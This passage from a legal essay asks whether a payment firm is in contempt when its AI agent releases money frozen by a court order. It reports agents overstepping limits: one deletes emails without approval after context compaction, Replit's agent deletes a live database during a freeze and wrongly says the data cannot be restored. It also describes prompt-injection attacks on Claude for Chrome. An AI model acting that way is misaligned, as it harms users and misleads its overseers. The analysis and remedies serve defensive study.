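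Under English law, a third party must have made that choice to be in contempt. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that proposes no reforms, considers a company whose AI system makes false statements to investors in messages that no human checks. Where an offence requires knowledge, the Commission explains, the court asks what the relevant person knew, not what the AI system knew. The company might escape criminal liability because no employee knew of the statements and even recklessness might be hard to prove. The paper does not discuss contempt, but its reasoning fits this case. Nobody at Fellgate knew about Hale's order or meant it to fail, so Fellgate should not be in contempt as a third party.

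If Fellgate were a respondent, it could argue, like the company with the unread inbox, that no person chose to make this payment. No English decision settles that point. Even if Fellgate lost, it would probably face no penalty. The claimant's best argument for a penalty would be that Fellgate's software had correctly identified the order and the customer two hours before the payment, and that Fellgate had designed a queue that nobody read until morning.

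### Only a lawyer saw the order

In the second version, the claimant's lawyers sent the order to Fellgate's legal department. A lawyer there read it at 12.50, acknowledged it and went into a meeting without telling anyone. The agent had no record of the order.

Under section 5.03, the lawyer's knowledge would ordinarily give Fellgate notice at 12.50. An exception applies if the person who learns the fact owes someone else a duty not to reveal it. That exception could apply to an outside lawyer for Fellgate who had learned of the order in confidence from another client, but not to an employee who received it on Fellgate's behalf.

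The facts resemble the earlier example of the compliance officer and the payments clerk, with software in the clerk's place. The lawyer did not know a transfer was due, so nobody had the necessary intention, and using software instead of a clerk does not change that. Fellgate should therefore not be in contempt as a third party.

The change does affect what a court might infer about the lawyer. In a firm with human clerks, a lawyer might honestly expect a clerk to question a transfer of £300,000. At Fellgate, the lawyer knows that the agent releases whatever customers request unless someone blocks it. If the lawyer had also seen Hale's transfer on that afternoon's list and could have stopped it with one message, a court could easily conclude that the lawyer meant it to go through.

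As a respondent, Fellgate would have little defence. It had been served, a responsible employee had read the order, and its system then did what the order forbade. The main dispute would be whether an hour and 40 minutes was a reasonable time for a lawyer to take to pass on an urgent message, and the answer would affect the penalty.

### The flag the agent did not check

A language model can use what it learned in training and the text it is currently given, called its context. Fellgate's customer database is in neither, so a program has to find a record and copy it into the context before the agent can use it. This step is called retrieval. In the third version, a compliance clerk read the order and marked Hale's account "do not pay" at 13.10. Fellgate had instructed the agent to check for such flags before every large transfer, but at 14.30 the agent looked up only the balance.

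An agent can skip a step like this even when the database has no fault. Unlike the trading program in *Quoine*, the agent does not follow a fixed sequence, so it may check one transfer and not the next under the same instructions.

Fellgate could hardly deny that it knew of the order, because a clerk had read it. *Campion* rejected a similar argument about a notice that staff had recorded but software had failed to find. It is less clear whether the agent "knew". Chopra illustrates ready access with a man who is asked if he knows the time and says yes while reaching for his phone. The agent could have checked the flag just as easily, but it never did.

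Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure how close a company was to knowing something. In simplified form, each way of finding a fact gets a score:

score = (1 − chance of error) ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time).

The company's score is the highest one available to it, and a court would decide how high the score had to be. With a reference time of one minute and a 1 per cent chance of error, the score would be about 0.96 if the flag took two seconds to look up, and about 0.02 if staff had to search paper files for an hour. Perrier would find actual knowledge only if the company had run the search. If the company could have run a good search but did not, it would have constructive knowledge, and deliberately avoiding an easy search would be evidence of wilful blindness.

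The formula makes the comparison look more exact than it is. The law doesn't set a reference time, and using one second instead of a minute lowers the score for the same two-second search to 0.33. Constructive knowledge is also not enough to put an English third party in contempt.

Perrier's approach is more useful as a guide to evidence. A log showing that the search took two seconds would not prove that anybody wanted Hale's money to leave. But suppose a manager removed the check to speed up transfers, learned that frozen money was leaving as a result, and refused to restore the check. A court could treat that refusal as a choice to let the money leave, and would not accept the two seconds saved as an excuse.

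Without such evidence, Fellgate should not be in contempt as a third party, because the clerk thought the flag would work. If it were a respondent, the clerk's good intentions would only reduce the penalty. Fellgate could have avoided the problem by setting the payment system to block all transfers from flagged accounts, including those the agent initiated.

### The instruction that disappeared

In the fourth version, a compliance officer typed an instruction to the agent at 12.50 not to release any transfer for Hale until she confirmed it. The agent acknowledged the instruction, and at 13.15 it refused a small payment, but at 14.30 it released the £300,000.

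The likely cause is the way agents handle long histories. An agent that reads email all day eventually fills its model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) explains that the model becomes slower and reasons less well even before then. The usual remedy is compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how the software sends the whole conversation to the model with a request for a summary, which then replaces the conversation. If Fellgate's software did this at 14.10 and the summary listed Hale's pending transfer but not the officer's instruction, the agent would have had no trace of the instruction 20 minutes later.

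*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar situation. The researchers asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until they said so. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to carry on. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so in 30 of them afterwards.

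The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails without approval in 2 of those 25 sessions, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction was therefore the main problem, but not the only one.

That experiment used one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In a wider test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long conversations and tried several methods of compaction, which kept an average of only 17 per cent of the instructions. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar effect across seven models and 1,323 test episodes. The violation rate rose from 0 to 30 per cent after compaction. All of those violations occurred where the summary had dropped the rule, and the rate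 in those episodes was 38 per cent. The effect was about eight times larger for an organisation's own policies than for strong safety norms. An instruction not to pay a particular customer is closer to an organisation's policy than to a safety norm.

More capable models lose instructions too, though some lose far fewer. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, the summaries lost about 6 per cent of users' requirements for what to build, but 37 per cent of their instructions about what not to do or touch. The paper suggests that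 a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions. The officer's instruction was also a prohibition, although results from programming may not carry over exactly to payments.

A fairly simple remedy is to keep standing instructions outside the summary. Wang and colleagues used a small second model to copy users' instructions into a separate register, which the software added back after each compaction. More than 90 per cent of the instructions survived, and the models complied in 93 to 96 per cent of tests. Chen used a similar method to preserve the rule and brought violations back to zero, using about 47 tokens.

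Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, apparently had this problem in February 2026. According to Goldman (2026) in Fortune, Yue had told OpenClaw to ask before acting, but it deleted her entire inbox, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as explaining that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, so the extent of the damage is uncertain.

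An agent may also ignore an instruction it still has. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he found it had deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze". The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he did, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Neither measure relies on the agent following a typed instruction to leave live data alone.

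Fellgate is least likely to be in contempt as a third party in this version, because its officer was trying to stop the payment. If Fellgate were a respondent, its position would be much like that of the concrete companies whose employees disobeyed instructions. The officer's effort should reduce the penalty. But researchers have published these results, so a firm that gives an agent control of customers' money will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the instruction to disappear.

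### An order that might be a forgery

In the fifth version, the agent labelled the claimant's email "possible phishing" at 12.34 and sent an alert to a security mailbox. Nobody read the alert before the money left.

The agent had reason to distrust the email. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so a stranger can put a sentence in an email that looks like an instruction from the firm. Engineers call this prompt injection. A well-designed agent takes instructions only from the people who run it and treats an incoming email as information about what the sender wants.

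Agents do not always recognise planted instructions. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) reports tests of a browser-using agent on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded in 23.6 per cent of cases without new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them, and most failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Newer agents may resist better, but a payment firm cannot safely assume that its agent will recognise every planted instruction.

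A genuine freezing order resembles a fraudulent email because it arrives without warning from a stranger, demands immediate action and threatens prison. If Fellgate trained its agent to obey any attachment that looked like a court order, a business rival could stop a customer's payroll by copying a court seal. But an agent trained to ignore all such attachments would also ignore genuine orders.

The agent could hold Hale's transfer for a short time without having to decide whether the order is genuine. It could also alert an employee, who could telephone the court or the claimant's law firm using a number found independently of the email. A forged order would then delay the transfer by perhaps half an hour. The hold should expire unless a person renews it, since otherwise anyone with an email account could stop anyone else's payments.

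Because nobody read the alert, Fellgate should not be in contempt as a third party. An employee who read it and honestly believed the order was fake would not have known of the order either. But she would be wilfully blind if she recognised the name of a real law firm, suspected that the order was genuine and decided not to telephone because Hale was a good customer.

If Fellgate were a respondent, the agent's doubts would not invalidate proper service. Fellgate would probably be in contempt but could expect little or no penalty. It would have a weaker excuse than an outsider for failing to check, because a company that is already being sued can ask its own lawyers whether the order is real.

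### Should the agent's receipt count?

The best argument for treating the agent's receipt as notice is that Fellgate would otherwise gain by replacing its staff. Suppose ten employees used to read the support inbox. One of them would have opened the claimant's email by about 12.40 and learned of the order in time to stop the transfer. After Fellgate replaced them with an agent that read the same email in a second, the company would not know of the order until the next morning, even though the claimant had done the same thing.

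Courts can already deal with a firm that automates to avoid orders, since that purpose is evidence of intent. But most firms will automate to save money, without thinking about court orders. Their cases could fall into what the Law Commission calls "liability gaps", where no person is liable for what an AI system does. Gervais and Nay would attribute the conduct of AI systems to the people and companies behind them, through existing rules such as those on employers and corporate attribution. That would make the payment Fellgate's act, but it would not establish the intention that contempt by a third party requires.

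The opposing argument is that a firm should not risk punishment because of a message that no human there has seen. If any receipt counted as notice, a claimant could put an order on page 40 of an attachment and send it to a chatbot that handles lost passwords. Claimants would have less reason to find the right department. Forged orders would also become more powerful, since a firm that feared contempt would program its agent to freeze assets before checking that the order was real, which would harm innocent customers. These dangers are greatest for a third party, which may never have heard of the dispute.

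Counting the agent's receipt as notice is harder to justify for contempt, which is a punishment, than for deciding who should bear the loss. The argument for making Fellgate bear the loss is that, like the creditors in the bankruptcy cases, it chose the software and can correct it.

### Between the two positions

One compromise would count the agent's receipt as notice only if the agent had identified the document as a court order, matched it to a customer and had the power to hold the payment. This is close to Chopra and White's test and would protect Fellgate from the order on page 40. But it would reward firms for using less capable agents. Fellgate could avoid notice by switching off the feature that recognises legal documents, and the claimant would then have to prove why Fellgate had switched it off.

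A published address would be a better basis for a rule. Each payment firm would have to publish one address for court orders and have someone monitor it. An order sent there would count as notice after a fixed period, such as an hour, even if nobody had read it. An order sent elsewhere would count once it reached that address or an employee who understood what it was. The firm would also need a reasonable system for forwarding misdirected orders, as under section 342(g) of the Bankruptcy Code.

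If a firm published no address, the claimant could send the order to any mailbox the firm used for customers, and the firm could not object to that choice. The court in *Ooki* took much the same approach when it accepted a help chat box because the DAO offered no other contact. Section 15(a) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, as reproduced in Justia's *2006 Minnesota Code* (2006), similarly refers to a system that the recipient "has designated or uses" for messages of the type sent. That wording covers both a firm that names an address and one that has only used an address for that purpose.

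If Fellgate had published no address, the hour would have run out at 13.33 and the payment would have been 57 minutes late. If it had published one and the claimant had used the support inbox by mistake, then in the first version of the case Fellgate would not yet have had notice, provided it had a reasonable system for forwarding messages. A queue that nobody reads until the next morning probably would not be a reasonable system, especially as the agent had recognised the order at 12.34 and could have forwarded it at once.

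A firm that misses the deadline should normally be liable to the claimant for some or all of the lost money, not held in contempt. Because of the House of Lords' decision in the Barclays case, Parliament would have to create that liability. It would also have to decide how the rule applies at night, when an agent can still release money but a small firm may not be able to afford someone to watch the mailbox. The firm could, however, program the agent to hold large transfers from any customer named in an order that no one has read until someone arrives in the morning.
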